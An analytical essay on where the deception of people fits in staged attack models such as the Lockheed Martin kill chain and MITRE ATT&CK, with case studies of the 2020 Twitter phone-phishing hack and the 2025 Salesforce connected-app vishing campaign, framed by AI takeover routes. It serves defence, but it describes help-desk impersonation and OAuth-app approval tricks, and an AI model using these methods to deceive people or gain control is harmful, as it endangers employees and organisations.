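# Where the manipulation of people enters multi-stage attacks, from kill-chain models to AI takeover scenarios

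## How staged attack models work and where they place the manipulation of people

A staged attack model describes an attack as a series of steps or goals. Security analysts use these models to work out what an intruder did and decide where to put defences. The two best known are the cyber kill chain, a seven-phase model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Their designers had computer intrusions in mind, but many intrusions depend on something a person does, such as opening a file, resetting a colleague's password or approving a payment.

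Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into unsafe actions. A human step is a step of an attack that succeeds only because a person does what the attacker needs. The attacker may have deceived or pressured that person, or the person may be a recruited insider, someone with legitimate access who knowingly helps. Analysts also use standard terms for the technical side of an attack. Initial access is the attacker's first foothold in a target's systems or accounts. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than that foothold gave, lateral movement means moving from one compromised system or account to others, and exfiltration means taking data out.

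Where human steps fall in an attack also matters outside computer security, in the debate over AI takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI sort these scenarios into routes, each named after its supposed main means: persuasion, cyber or weapons. This sorting makes most sense if manipulating people and breaking into machines are separate activities, and less if attacks tend to be interleaved, with human and technical steps alternating and each making the next possible. Staged models seem well suited to settling which is the case, because they divide an attack into pieces small enough to label, but they differ in where they place the deceived person.

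### The cyber kill chain

Lockheed Martin's model comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*. They took the phrase "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging a target, then assessing the result. It is called a chain because a deficiency at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin were defenders, and they used the idea to describe the phases of attacks against them by well-funded groups that spent years trying to steal defence and trade secrets.

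1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses and social relationships from public websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines malicious software with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in a file that someone can receive, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target. Lockheed Martin's incident team saw email attachments, websites and USB drives most often between 2004 and 2010.
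4. Exploitation: the attacker's code starts to run, usually through a flaw in an application or operating system.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, so that the attacker keeps a presence inside.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine connects out to a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for. Usually that is exfiltration, though it can be damage to data or a jump to further systems.

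An attacker has to get through all seven stages of the kill chain, and from this Hutchins and colleagues draw their best-known claim, that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". This reverses the conventional wisdom that the attacker has the advantage because the attacker needs to succeed only once while the defender must succeed every time. They also argue that attackers reuse tools and infrastructure because making new ones for every attempt is expensive, so defenders can recognise whatever an attacker repeats.

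Their evidence is a case from March 2009, when the Lockheed Martin team caught three emails sent to small sets of chosen recipients on 3, 4 and 23 March, each carrying a malicious attachment. The first two relied on a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had documented but not yet patched. The third relied on a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about, so no patch existed and no scanner had a description of it. The team still recognised and stopped the third email because the attacker had reused the same backdoor, the same method of encrypting it, and an internet address from 4 March. None of the three attempts reached the seventh phase.

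This is a defender's account of its own success against a single adversary, and it cannot show how often attackers are careless enough to reuse parts of earlier attacks. It also shows a limit of the one-link claim, because breaking a link stopped one attempt but the attacker was back the next day. A broken link ends an attack for good only if it was a binding step, meaning one for which the attacker has no substitute. In March 2009 the attacker replaced the exploit, the sender's identity and the subject matter without much trouble. All three attempts went through the inbox of a chosen person. We can't tell from the case whether that person was binding, since Hutchins and colleagues list websites and USB drives as alternatives, though these often need a person's cooperation too.

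People appear in three of the seven phases. In reconnaissance they are sources of information. Exploitation normally targets a software flaw, but according to the paper it "could also more simply exploit the users themselves". In delivery the person is on the defending side. The paper includes a grid of the seven phases against six kinds of defensive action (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), which lists "vigilant user" as a way to detect delivery. Every other entry in the grid is a technical measure. For exploitation, the entries are a detection system on the host, patching and a memory protection feature, none of which helps when the attacker exploits a user. The 2011 paper therefore recognises that attackers can exploit users but gives no specific defence against it.

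Phases five to seven involve no deceived person, and the seventh covers everything the attacker does inside the network, from lateral movement to theft. When someone gives up a password over the phone, the attacker can simply sign in with it, without delivering a weaponized file or installing a backdoor. Hutchins and colleagues tell analysts who detect a late phase to assume that all the earlier ones succeeded, and to go back and reconstruct them. This is good advice when an attack began with an emailed file, but after a phone call several of those earlier phases never took place, and an analyst could waste a lot of time looking for them.

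### ATT&CK, a matrix of goals

MITRE arranges ATT&CK as a matrix rather than a sequence of phases. Each column is a tactic, which is a goal such as gaining a foothold or staying out of sight. The entries in a column are techniques for reaching that goal, and many are divided into sub-techniques. The Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary corporate networks, is the relevant one here; mobile phones and industrial control systems have separate matrices. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of 13 October 2026 has 15 Enterprise tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 19, from April, gave 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. Version 20 also adds AI-related techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

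The columns run from Reconnaissance and Resource Development through Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, and Command and Control to Exfiltration and Impact. An attacker can skip columns, return to them or work in several at once, although people often read them as a timeline. Microsoft, in its guide to the cyber kill chain, notes that ATT&CK has similar stages but "doesn't follow a linear order". A single technique can also serve more than one goal. Attackers can use Account Manipulation, for instance, both to keep their access and to raise it.

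ATT&CK therefore has no chain of steps for defenders to break. An analyst can use it to name each thing the attacker did, but has to work out the order of the steps, and which depended on which, from the evidence of the case. It does record real behaviour, because MITRE lists the groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have used most of the techniques. The lists depend on what companies and governments choose to publish, so their length is a poor guide to how common a technique is.

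Several techniques work only if an attacker deceives or wears down a person. The table sets out the main ones by tactic.

| Tactic | Technique | What the attacker needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Phishing for Information (T1598) | Gives away information, such as a password, that helps a later attack |
| Initial Access | Phishing (T1566) | Opens an attachment, follows a link or acts on a call |
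| Execution | User Execution (T1204) | Runs the attacker's file or command |
| Stealth | Social Engineering (T1684), with Impersonation (T1684.001) and Email Spoofing (T1684.002) | Carries out or approves an action that looks routine |
| Credential Access | Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation (T1621) | Approves a login prompt that the attacker triggered |
| Lateral Movement | Internal Spearphishing (T1534) | Trusts a message from a colleague's hijacked account |

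These techniques were numbered T1598, T1204, T1621 and T1534 before version 20. MITRE renumbers entries when it reorganises, so anyone building a tool on these numbers should check the live catalogue.

The six techniques sit in six different columns. In ATT&CK, manipulation begins before the attacker has any access and continues well inside the network, where the kill chain does not include it. The list could also include GUI Input Capture (T1056.002), which Glexia's *Enterprise ATT&CK Matrix*, a security firm's copy of the catalogue, places under Collection. In this technique, malicious software imitates a genuine window so that the user types a password into it.

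The rows also overlap. The definition in MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) includes "common social engineering patterns such as Phishing and Spearphishing Voice", which already have their own entries under Initial Access. One deceptive phone call can therefore get two or three labels, depending on who labels it, so counting labels would be a bad way to measure how much of an attack relied on manipulating people.

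MITRE covers pressure less thoroughly than deception. The same definition includes scare tactics and threats of repercussions for people who do not comply. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, lists new wording in version 19 on how attackers use AI services for research, including gathering derogatory information about individuals for extortion or coercion. Recruitment gets the least coverage. MITRE defines social engineering as influencing users, and a willing accomplice who acts for money or conviction does not fit that description well. The "recruiting processes" mentioned in the entry are fake job offers.

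### Privilege Escalation and Exfiltration

The table omits gaining higher privileges and removing data, the two goals that determine how bad an intrusion gets.

Under Privilege Escalation, MITRE describes the common approaches as taking advantage of "system weaknesses, misconfigurations, and vulnerabilities". At least one entry also depends on a person. In Elevated Execution with Prompt (T1548.004), a program asks the user for credentials through a standard programming interface that never checks whether the program comes from a reputable source. Success depends on the user trusting the program, though MITRE's summary does not mention deception. The entry for Bypass User Account Control (T1548.002) also mentions a user, but only to explain the safeguard being bypassed, in which Windows may ask for confirmation before a program gains administrator rights. In Elevated Execution with Prompt,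 the user is responding to a dialog window, which hardly resembles a colleague or help desk being persuaded to grant greater rights.

The Exfiltration column mentions people even less. Before version 20, MITRE listed nine techniques there, almost all of them about how data is sent, such as over another protocol, through a web service, to a cloud account, or in a transfer timed to blend in with normal traffic. People come up only under Exfiltration Over Physical Medium (T1052), where data may leave an isolated network on a device "introduced by a user". MITRE does not specify whether somebody tricked or paid that user, or whether the user was just careless.

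Attackers still manipulate people at these points. The Impersonation page in MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) lists 24 groups, campaigns and malicious programs. Among them is the extortion group LAPSUS$, whose members gained access to privileged accounts by phoning help desks and posing as legitimate users. Scattered Spider, another criminal group, got help-desk staff to reset passwords and the tokens for multi-factor authentication (the extra proof of identity that a login requires). MITRE records the LAPSUS$ calls under Stealth, though they gave the group higher access rights.

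MITRE's advice on detecting social engineering is consistent with this. MITRE suggests watching for password resets, role changes, external sharing and new access tokens shortly after a user has dealt with a message, an invitation or a help-desk request. A role change is privilege escalation, and external sharing is one way for data to leave. MITRE therefore expects manipulation to lead to both, but lists it in a separate column from these results.

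A defender who works through the techniques in the Privilege Escalation column will patch software and tighten settings but won't come across the advice to verify help-desk resets, which is filed under T1684. Anyone who counts human steps by column will conclude that people matter for getting in and hardly matter afterwards, but only because of how the techniques are filed. A sounder method is to start from the incident, establish what the person did, and then look at what the attacker could do afterwards that they couldn't do before.

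### Why social engineering sits under Stealth

MITRE created T1684 on 14 April 2026 and listed it for Windows, macOS, Linux, office software and online services. It filed the technique only under Stealth, although most people would guess that tricking somebody on the phone belongs in the column for ways of getting in. MITRE gives no reason in the entry, so any explanation is an inference from how the catalogue works and from what changed that month.

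The column was new. Up to version 18, ATT&CK had one large tactic, Defense Evasion, for everything attackers do to avoid being caught. Version 19, released on 28 April, split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. D3 Security, in *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, reported the reasoning Cat Self gave in a conference talk before the change, which was that a tactic should stand for an attacker's goal and that evasion ran through the whole of an attack. According to Positive Technologies, in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth covers blending into normal operations while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers breaking the tools or switching them off.

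Social engineering fits that description of Stealth well. MITRE's definition ends with the words "while minimizing technical indicators", and the rest of the entry describes how. When an employee who is authorised to reset passwords resets one, the log records a routine action, and there may be no malicious file. This would also explain why MITRE's detection advice relies so heavily on timing and unusual relationships, such as an approval outside working hours soon after a message from a stranger.

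Some of this placement is probably inherited as well. Impersonation and Email Spoofing became sub-techniques of T1684 in version 19, and both probably came from Defense Evasion when MITRE broke up that tactic. Email Spoofing fits Defense Evasion because its purpose is to hide. The spoofing page in MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes attackers who forge the sender's details on an email and exploit weak authentication settings to "conceal social engineering attempts". The remedy for spoofing is a technical filter, while the remedy for Impersonation is training people to confirm requests through a separate channel.

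There are also good reasons to object to this placement. MITRE defines a tactic as the attacker's goal, and a criminal who phones a help desk wants the password; avoiding detection is a side benefit. MITRE itself writes that the group Storm-1811 impersonates support staff "during initial access to victim environments". ATT&CK allows a technique to appear under more than one tactic, and this one could have appeared under Initial Access, Credential Access and Privilege Escalation. In defense of the placement, Phishing already covers initial access, and listing this technique under Initial Access alone would have hidden every later use. The most reasonable reading is that the placement reflects how a manipulation looks to the defender. An analyst can learn very little from it about when in the attack the manipulation happened or what it achieved.

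### Eighteen phases, and whether one is enough for people

The Unified Kill Chain is a hybrid of the kill chain, which follows a strict sequence, and ATT&CK, whose columns are unordered. Microsoft credits it to Paul Pols, who developed it in 2017 with the Dutch security company Fox-IT and Leiden University. Pols's *The Unified Kill Chain* sets out to unite and extend the existing models while keeping the phases in order from beginning to end, which ATT&CK does not do.

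*The Unified Kill Chain* divides an attack into 18 phases, grouped into three broad stages called in, through and out. The phases are reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defense evasion, command and control, pivoting, discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access, lateral movement, collection, exfiltration, impact and objectives. Pols splits the overloaded seventh phase of the earlier kill chain into its parts. He also makes social engineering, previously a remark under "exploitation", a separate fourth phase, which he defines as techniques "aimed at the manipulation of people to perform unsafe actions".

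*So, I climbed to the top of the pyramid of pain* (Katos, Rosenorn-Lanng and colleagues, 2025) objects that one phase in 18 is still far too few for the manipulation of people. One of its examples is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The attacker may need someone to click a link at the start, or may exploit a software flaw that requires no user action. Either way, the attacker needs the victim to pay, and that comes at the very end, under objectives. The countdown clock and the negotiation chat are tools for manipulating a person, and they operate some fourteen phases after the one that Pols reserves for manipulation. The other example, the romance scam, is technically simple and consists of months of contact, for which no existing kill chain has a place.

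The ransomware example is the stronger of the two. A ransomware gang can replace the deceptive email with a software flaw, but it has no comparable substitute for the payment unless it can find a buyer for stolen data. The binding human step therefore comes late, and a model whose only human phase is near the start draws attention to the replaceable one. Pols partly addresses this by defining his final phase as the "socio-technical objectives" of an attack, which leaves room for people's actions. An analyst could also apply the fourth phase again wherever it recurs, but that would give up the ordering that was the reason for having a chain.

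Katos and colleagues propose a separate eight-stage chain for the human side of an attack. The attacker profiles the target, assesses the target's vulnerabilities, designs a personalised approach, establishes trust, triggers an emotion, sustains the engagement, steers the target to an action and finally covers the traces of the manipulation. They use this Human Layer Kill Chain and Lockheed Martin's kill chain as two axes, so that an analyst can plot an attack as a path on a plane. Parts of the path that need no user are in what they call the zero-click zone.

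The framework also gives typical durations and a critical stage for three kinds of fraud. Tech-support scams last up to 48 hours and depend on triggering an emotion; business email compromise takes 2 to 14 days and depends on trust; romance scams run for 3 to 18 months and depend on sustained engagement. These figures are illustrations, and there is little evidence for the framework as a whole. In a reported training session, people with no preparation picked out manipulation tactics in a set of emails. This gives some support to the claim that lay people can use such categories, but it is not evidence that using them stops more attacks. The plane does show, as a single line cannot, that an attack may be advancing on the human side while nothing happens on the technical side.

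### A kill chain for persuasion

Some operations consist entirely of manipulation, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published a model for them. Ben Nimmo, who led the company's threat intelligence work, wrote it with Eric Hutchins, who co-wrote the 2011 paper before joining Meta's team on influence operations. SecurityWeek's *Meta Develops New Kill Chain Thesis* describes the model as meant for online operations with human targets, including cyberattacks, influence operations, fraud, human trafficking and terrorist recruitment.

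Its ten phases are acquiring assets, disguising assets, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defenses, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets and enabling longevity. Operators need assets, such as accounts and websites, before they can talk to anyone, so the first two phases come before the point where Lockheed Martin's chain begins. Two phases cover contact with people. In indiscriminate engagement, operators put out material for whoever happens to see it, and in targeted engagement they approach chosen individuals or groups. One phase, compromising assets, covers break-ins.

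In Meta's model, a compromise is one episode in a campaign of contact with people, whereas in the 2011 chain, exploiting the user was an alternative to exploiting a software flaw within one technical phase. Meta's model is also modular, and it drops the older paper's strictest assumption, that every operation goes through every phase. That weakens the idea that defenders can stop an operation by breaking one link, and Meta accordingly claims a more modest benefit: investigators can look for the earliest moment at which they might detect and disrupt an operation, and can use a common vocabulary to compare cases with other companies and law enforcement.

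Nimmo and Hutchins try the model on three cases. DCLeaks was a website that published hacked emails during the 2016 American election, PeaceData was a sham news outlet, and V_V was an anti-vaccine harassment movement that Meta removed in 2021. DCLeaks combined two routes, since its material came from break-ins and its purpose was to influence readers. Classifying it as only "cyber" or only "persuasion" would leave out half of the operation. But it is a single case that Nimmo and Hutchins chose themselves, so it cannot establish how typical this combination is.

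### One invented intrusion in three models

Suppose an attacker wants a freight company's customer records. The attacker collects staff names from public sources, then phones the help desk posing as an employee, and the agent resets that employee's login. The attacker signs in with the new password and looks around. The account has limited rights, so the attacker uses it to message an administrator, who takes the message as genuine and widens the account's permissions. The attacker then copies the records to an outside cloud service, having used no malicious software at any stage.

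| Event | Cyber kill chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker collects staff names | Reconnaissance (1) | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance (1) |
| Help-desk agent resets the login | Exploitation (4), of a user | Stealth (Impersonation); the sign-in that follows is Initial Access | Social engineering (4) |
| Administrator widens the permissions | Actions on objectives (7) | Stealth (Impersonation) and Lateral Movement (Internal Spearphishing); the new rights are Privilege Escalation | Social engineering (4) again, with privilege escalation (11) as the result |
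| Attacker copies the records out | Actions on objectives (7) | Exfiltration | Exfiltration (16) |

Some of these placements are debatable, and the phone call could arguably go under delivery in the kill chain, but the models would still disagree. The kill chain's weaponization, installation and command-and-control phases stay empty, and its final phase does not distinguish the administrator's mistake from copying files. ATT&CK puts both deceptions under Stealth, and an analyst needs further entries to show that one gave a foothold and the other gave power. Pols's model puts both in phase four, although the administrator was deceived after the attacker had explored the network (discovery, phase ten). In Meta's terms, both would be targeted engagement, each followed by the compromise of an asset.

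The statement that an attacker manipulated someone "at the initial access stage" or "at the exploitation stage" has no fixed meaning until the reader knows which model defines the stage. Who acted, what that person believed at the time (if the source says so), and what the attacker could do next stay the same across models. At the freight company, a help-desk agent who thought the caller was a colleague gave the attacker a foothold, and an administrator who thought a message came from a colleague gave the attacker wider rights. Manipulation and access were interleaved in this intrusion, because the phone call gave the attacker a real account, and the administrator had reason to trust a message sent from that account.

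None of the three placements shows which step the attacker could not have worked around. If the agent had called the employee back on a known number, this attempt would have failed there. The attacker might then have phoned another agent, found an unpatched server and bypassed the help desk, or given up. To tell whether the attacker could have worked around a step, we need to know what alternatives they had, which the staged models leave out and official accounts of real intrusions mention only occasionally.

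## Phone calls at three stages: Twitter in 2020 and Salesforce customers in 2025

In July 2020, a small group of hackers phoned employees of Twitter, the social media company now called X, and claimed to be from its IT department. From late 2024, criminals began making the same claim to employees of companies that keep their customer records with Salesforce, a provider of business software. In both cases, the callers typically said they were dealing with a connection problem. At Twitter, a first round of calls gave the hackers initial access, and a second round gave them permissions they still lacked. At the Salesforce customers, one call could give the criminals access to the data and a way to extract it. Most of this difference comes from the permissions of the employee who answered the phone.

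### Twitter, 14 and 15 July 2020

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's financial regulator, carried out the fullest investigation because the hackers had taken over the Twitter accounts of cryptocurrency firms it supervises. Its October 2020 report drew on subpoenas, interviews and documents. According to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*, a summary of that report, the hackers took over the accounts roughly 24 hours after the first calls.

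The calls started on the afternoon of 14 July. Twitter's staff were working remotely and often had trouble with the virtual private network, the encrypted connection to internal systems. The callers used personal information about employees to sound genuine and directed them to a fake Twitter login page. Twitter also required a second proof of identity, which some employees supplied, apparently believing they were logging in as usual.

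Other employees were suspicious, and some reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud monitoring team, according to DFS. The attackers deceived some employees, but DFS found no evidence that anyone at Twitter knowingly helped them.

The first employee whose login the hackers obtained did not have access to the tools that Twitter's support staff use to manage users' accounts. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes DFS as saying that the hackers instead read internal web pages, including ones about how to reach other internal applications. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) gives the same order of events and adds that this knowledge enabled the hackers to target other employees who did have the account tools. They went after those employees on 15 July, including some who handled sensitive legal requests from around the world.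 Cooley, a law lecturer at New York University, reports in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (2020) that four employees in all gave up their login details.

The table below classifies each step by its result. MITRE would file the phone calls themselves under Phishing or Impersonation, whatever they achieved.

| Step | Person deceived | What the hackers could do next | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
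|---|---|---|---|
| First calls, 14 July | Employees without account tools | Enter Twitter's internal network | Initial Access |
| Reading internal web pages | Nobody | Work out whose login they needed | Discovery |
| Second round, 15 July | Employees with account tools | Take control of users' accounts | Privilege Escalation |
| Using the account tools | Nobody | Post as the account holder, read messages, download data | Collection, Exfiltration and Impact |
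| Fraudulent posts | Twitter's users | Receive bitcoin | Impact |

### The second round as privilege escalation

On the evening of 14 July the hackers could read internal pages. A day later, according to DFS, they had tools "allowing them to take over any Twitter user's account". They gained this access by getting colleagues with better permissions to hand over their logins, not by raising the first employee's permissions. Analysts usually expect a technical exploit at this step, but neither Twitter nor the summaries of the DFS report describe a software flaw or configuration mistake that would explain the added access.

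This was also lateral movement, since the hackers went from one employee's account to another's, and a single move can serve two ATT&CK tactics. But they already had a working account on the network, and a second one with the same rights would have been of little use. They chose the next people to deceive because of the rights those people had.

The second round of calls seems to count as privilege escalation because, in the attack as it happened, it built on what the hackers had learned inside Twitter and turned a limited foothold into a powerful one. A better objection is that it was simply another case of initial access, since the hackers phoned these employees too and could in principle have phoned them first. So many employees had the tools (ITPro, *More than 1,000 Twitter employees had the security access needed*) that a lucky first call might have reached one of them. The first round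 was therefore useful but perhaps not indispensable.

The binding step was obtaining the login of at least one person with account tools, because nothing in the record suggests that the hackers had another way to take over accounts. They didn't need any particular employee, though. Several people saw through the calls, but the attack went ahead because the hackers could phone somebody else. Many technical exploits stop working once a company patches the flaw everywhere, whereas one employee's refusal protects only that employee's account unless a warning reaches the others.

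The second round would also have been hard to spot in Twitter's records. Security teams commonly watch for accounts that suddenly gain access rights, but no account did. The records would have shown support staff signing in, possibly from an unfamiliar connection, and using tools they were entitled to use.

### From hijacked accounts to the public's money

According to Twitter's final figures, from 30 July 2020, the hackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private message inboxes of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. Twitter had earlier reported up to eight downloads, none from a verified account. The Justice Department's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* describes about 130 accounts as compromised, without separating those the hackers targeted from those they used, so Twitter's breakdown is the better guide.

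Shortly after gaining control of the tools, the hackers began discussing the sale of short, early usernames, which collectors prize. Just before 2 p.m. on 15 July they hijacked several of these accounts and posted screenshots of an internal Twitter tool. They then took over the accounts of a cryptocurrency trader and firms such as Binance and Coinbase. After that, they posted from accounts with millions of followers, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Apple, and promised to double any bitcoin that people sent.

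DFS put the proceeds at about $118,000. In charges from July 2020, the Justice Department alleged more than 400 transfers worth more than $100,000 in total. These figures suggest that the average payment was a few hundred dollars, so the scheme depended on deceiving hundreds of people.

These people were outside the company, and no patch or password rule at Twitter could have protected them once the posts were up. They believed that a famous person or company was making the offer, and the posts did come from the real accounts. The phone calls had led to access to those accounts, and the hackers used the owners' credibility to deceive a different and much larger group. In the terms of the previous section, this is an interleaved attack whose last step, the public's payment, is a human one.

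Defenders could still act at that late point. Cooley writes that Coinbase, Square, Gemini and Bitstamp, all regulated by DFS, responded quickly to block attempted transfers to the hackers' bitcoin addresses. They had no part in Twitter's security, but they could interrupt the last step because the money passed through them.

The scam depended on deceiving the public, but the hackers had another source of income. According to the IRS's *U.K. citizen sentenced to five years for cybercrime offenses* (2023), members of the conspiracy also sold access to accounts, and the man sentenced, Joseph James O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for one of them. (His sentence also covered several other crimes.) Buyers like O'Connor knew what they were getting, so the hackers could still have made some money if every follower had ignored the posts.

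DFS was more worried that hackers could use such access to interfere with an election. Its report, published weeks before the 2020 presidential election, concluded that the ease of the attack showed how vulnerable Twitter was to an "election-related hacking attempt". Nobody attempted this in July 2020, but the projection is plausible because the hackers controlled a presidential candidate's account, which they used to advertise a bitcoin scam.

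### Controls that might have stopped the Twitter intrusion

Prosecutors described the attack as a mix of technical breaches and social engineering. The technical part was an imitation login page, the prompt use of stolen logins and some browsing of internal pages. DFS called the hackers "unsophisticated", and their alleged leader was 17 years old. The attack was powerful because a support employee's login let them use Twitter's own support tools, which had wide reach.

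Phishing-resistant authentication is the control most likely to have stopped both rounds. A physical security key, for example, responds only to the genuine site, so an employee fooled by an imitation has nothing useful to give away there. Twitter's multi-factor authentication relied on the employee to notice that a request was illegitimate. With phishing-resistant authentication, the method the hackers used would have failed at the first call and again at the second, though they might have looked for another way in and had enough potential targets to try several times.

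Limiting access to Twitter's internal tools would have affected only the second round of calls. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told investors that the company had fallen behind on protecting employees against social engineering and on restricting its internal tools. Former security employees told the same outlet that management had often put off security upgrades in favour of consumer features. Giving fewer employees access to account tools would have left the hackers fewer useful targets, but it probably wouldn't have been enough alone, because the hackers were specifically looking for employees with that access. Requiring a second employee to approve changes to prominent accounts seems more promising, because the hackers would then have had to deceive two people for each takeover or control two suitable logins.

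Restricting access can also slow a company's work, which helps to explain why companies leave access broad. After the attack, Twitter sharply cut access to its tools and warned users that it would be slower to answer support requests and reports of abusive posts.

The reports from employees who found the calls suspicious look like the easiest missed chance. TechTarget notes that it is unclear what, if anything, the fraud monitoring team did with them. If the reports arrived on 14 July, Twitter had some hours to warn support staff before the second round. But the summaries don't include the time of the reports, and a company-wide warning sent during the attack would still have had to reach the right person before the caller did. According to CNN (2020), Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time, so it may also have lacked an obvious person to decide whether to send a warning.

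### Salesforce customers, 2025: approving an app

Google tracks the group behind the Salesforce calls as UNC6040. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (first published June 2025) reports that in every case it observed, the attackers manipulated users and exploited no flaw in Salesforce's software. The FBI's warning notice *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (12 September 2025) dates the group's activity back to October 2024 and says that the callers commonly phoned companies' call centres.

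Salesforce customers can link other programs, called connected apps, to their data. After someone with sufficient rights approves an app once, Salesforce issues it an OAuth token, which the app can then use in place of a password. Data Loader, Salesforce's program for moving records in bulk, can work this way. In the typical case, the employee on the phone approved an app that belonged to the attackers, often a modified copy of Data Loader. The employee thought this was part of resolving an IT support request. The attackers could then search the company's customer records and download them.

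The Twitter hackers needed a day, several deceived employees and some study of internal pages to get from the first call to what they wanted. In the Salesforce attacks, a single approval of an app let the attackers in and gave them a lasting connection, since the FBI says an approved app bypasses password resets, as well as multi-factor authentication and login monitoring. The attackers also took the data out through this connection, which the company itself had permitted and which looked like one of its ordinary integrations. Google's analysts saw the group begin to take data immediately after gaining access.

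The employee's approval covered three stages of the 2011 kill chain at once, exploitation, installation, and command and control, so only the theft remained. In ATT&CK, it served Initial Access and Persistence and opened the channel for Exfiltration. MITRE lists the campaign as an example of Impersonation, and therefore under Stealth. That label partly fits, because the FBI's main worry about the approved apps is that their activity can pass for that of a trusted integration. But an analyst couldn't tell from the label that the data was already leaving.

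Exfiltration followed very soon after access, but the two remained separate steps. In one intrusion the attacker took only about 10% of the data before the victim noticed and revoked access. In June 2025 attackers reached a Google Salesforce system that held contact details and notes on small and medium-sized businesses, and Google says they had only a short time before it cut them off. In another case the attacker ran many small test queries before extracting whole tables. These intervals gave defenders a chance to detect the intrusion, but the attackers did not need to manipulate anyone else during them, so defenders could not rely on another employee becoming suspicious.

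The calls served different purposes even within this campaign. In some cases the callers got employees to give up their passwords and authentication codes, much as at Twitter, and the attackers then added the app themselves, which gave them access to the data.

The Salesforce attackers needed only one round of calls because the employees they reached, apparently including some in customer support, had the right to approve a connected app. According to the FBI, approval must come from an administrator or a "sufficiently privileged user". If those employees had lacked that right, the attackers would have had to find and deceive someone who had it, as the Twitter hackers did in their second round.

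### Other cloud accounts, then extortion

Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that, after stealing Salesforce data, the attackers sometimes moved through victims' networks and took data from other cloud platforms, such as Microsoft 365 and Okta, a service that manages employees' logins. They used employees' credentials that they had collected through fake login pages or further manipulation by phone. This order is unusual, since Pols's Unified Kill Chain places lateral movement through a network two phases before data exfiltration.

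The extortionists then called or emailed employees of the victim company and demanded payment in bitcoin within 72 hours. According to the FBI, the demands came days to months after the theft and threatened publication of the stolen data. Google's analysts track the extortion separately, as UNC6240, and suggest that the long gap could mean the thieves had a partner who specialised in making money from stolen data. The extortionists claimed to be ShinyHunters, an established hacking group, and the analysts thought it likely that they used the name to add pressure.

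In this last human step, the attackers pressured companies to pay. The employee who took the first call had been deceived about who was calling and what the approval would do, but the company that received the demand knew it was dealing with criminals and had to decide whether to pay. It could refuse, though it couldn't undo the theft. Neither Google nor the FBI gives the number of victims or payments, so these accounts don't show how often companies paid. The attackers' leverage depended on what they had happened to steal. Google says the data from its own system was basic and mostly public, so a threat to publish it would carry little weight.

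### Why the best control differs

The authentication that would probably have stopped the Twitter hackers would have done little against the app used in the Salesforce attacks, because an employee could log in to the genuine site with the strongest security key available and then approve the app. Google's analysts still recommend multi-factor authentication everywhere, though they accept that callers may trick users into completing the check. Phishing-resistant forms would help against callers who asked for codes.

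Companies can address the point of failure more directly by limiting who may approve connected apps and keeping a list of allowed apps. With such a list, an employee could have followed every instruction on the call and the unfamiliar app would still have had no access. The attackers would then have had to deceive an administrator into changing the list, a larger and stranger request. Google also advises companies to accept logins and app approvals only from known internet addresses, and to raise an alarm or block the transfer when someone downloads a large volume of records. An alarm comes after the deception has succeeded, so it can only reduce the loss, as in the case where the attacker got away with a tenth of the data.

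The attackers' technical tools were the modified app, the fake login pages and the services that disguised their internet addresses. Much of this changed over time. The group moved from Data Loader to its own programs, began registering its apps through hijacked accounts of unrelated organisations, and automated the collection of data after the call, but it kept the phone call itself. This suggests that UNC6040 found the call hardest to replace, although a group may also keep a method simply because it works.

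In August 2025 a separate group, UNC6395, stole the same kind of data from Salesforce customers as the phone campaign had, using compromised tokens for Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, which customers can connect to Salesforce. The FBI's notice mentions no phone call in this second campaign, but it doesn't explain how the group got the tokens, so someone may have been deceived earlier. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which ended that access for every customer at once. A company that had trained its staff to resist deceptive phone calls would still have been exposed to this attack.

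### Scattered Spider and whether the method is still current

At Twitter and at the Salesforce customers, the caller pretended to be IT support and deceived an ordinary employee. Callers from the criminal group Scattered Spider instead pretend to be employees and deceive help desk workers into resetting passwords.

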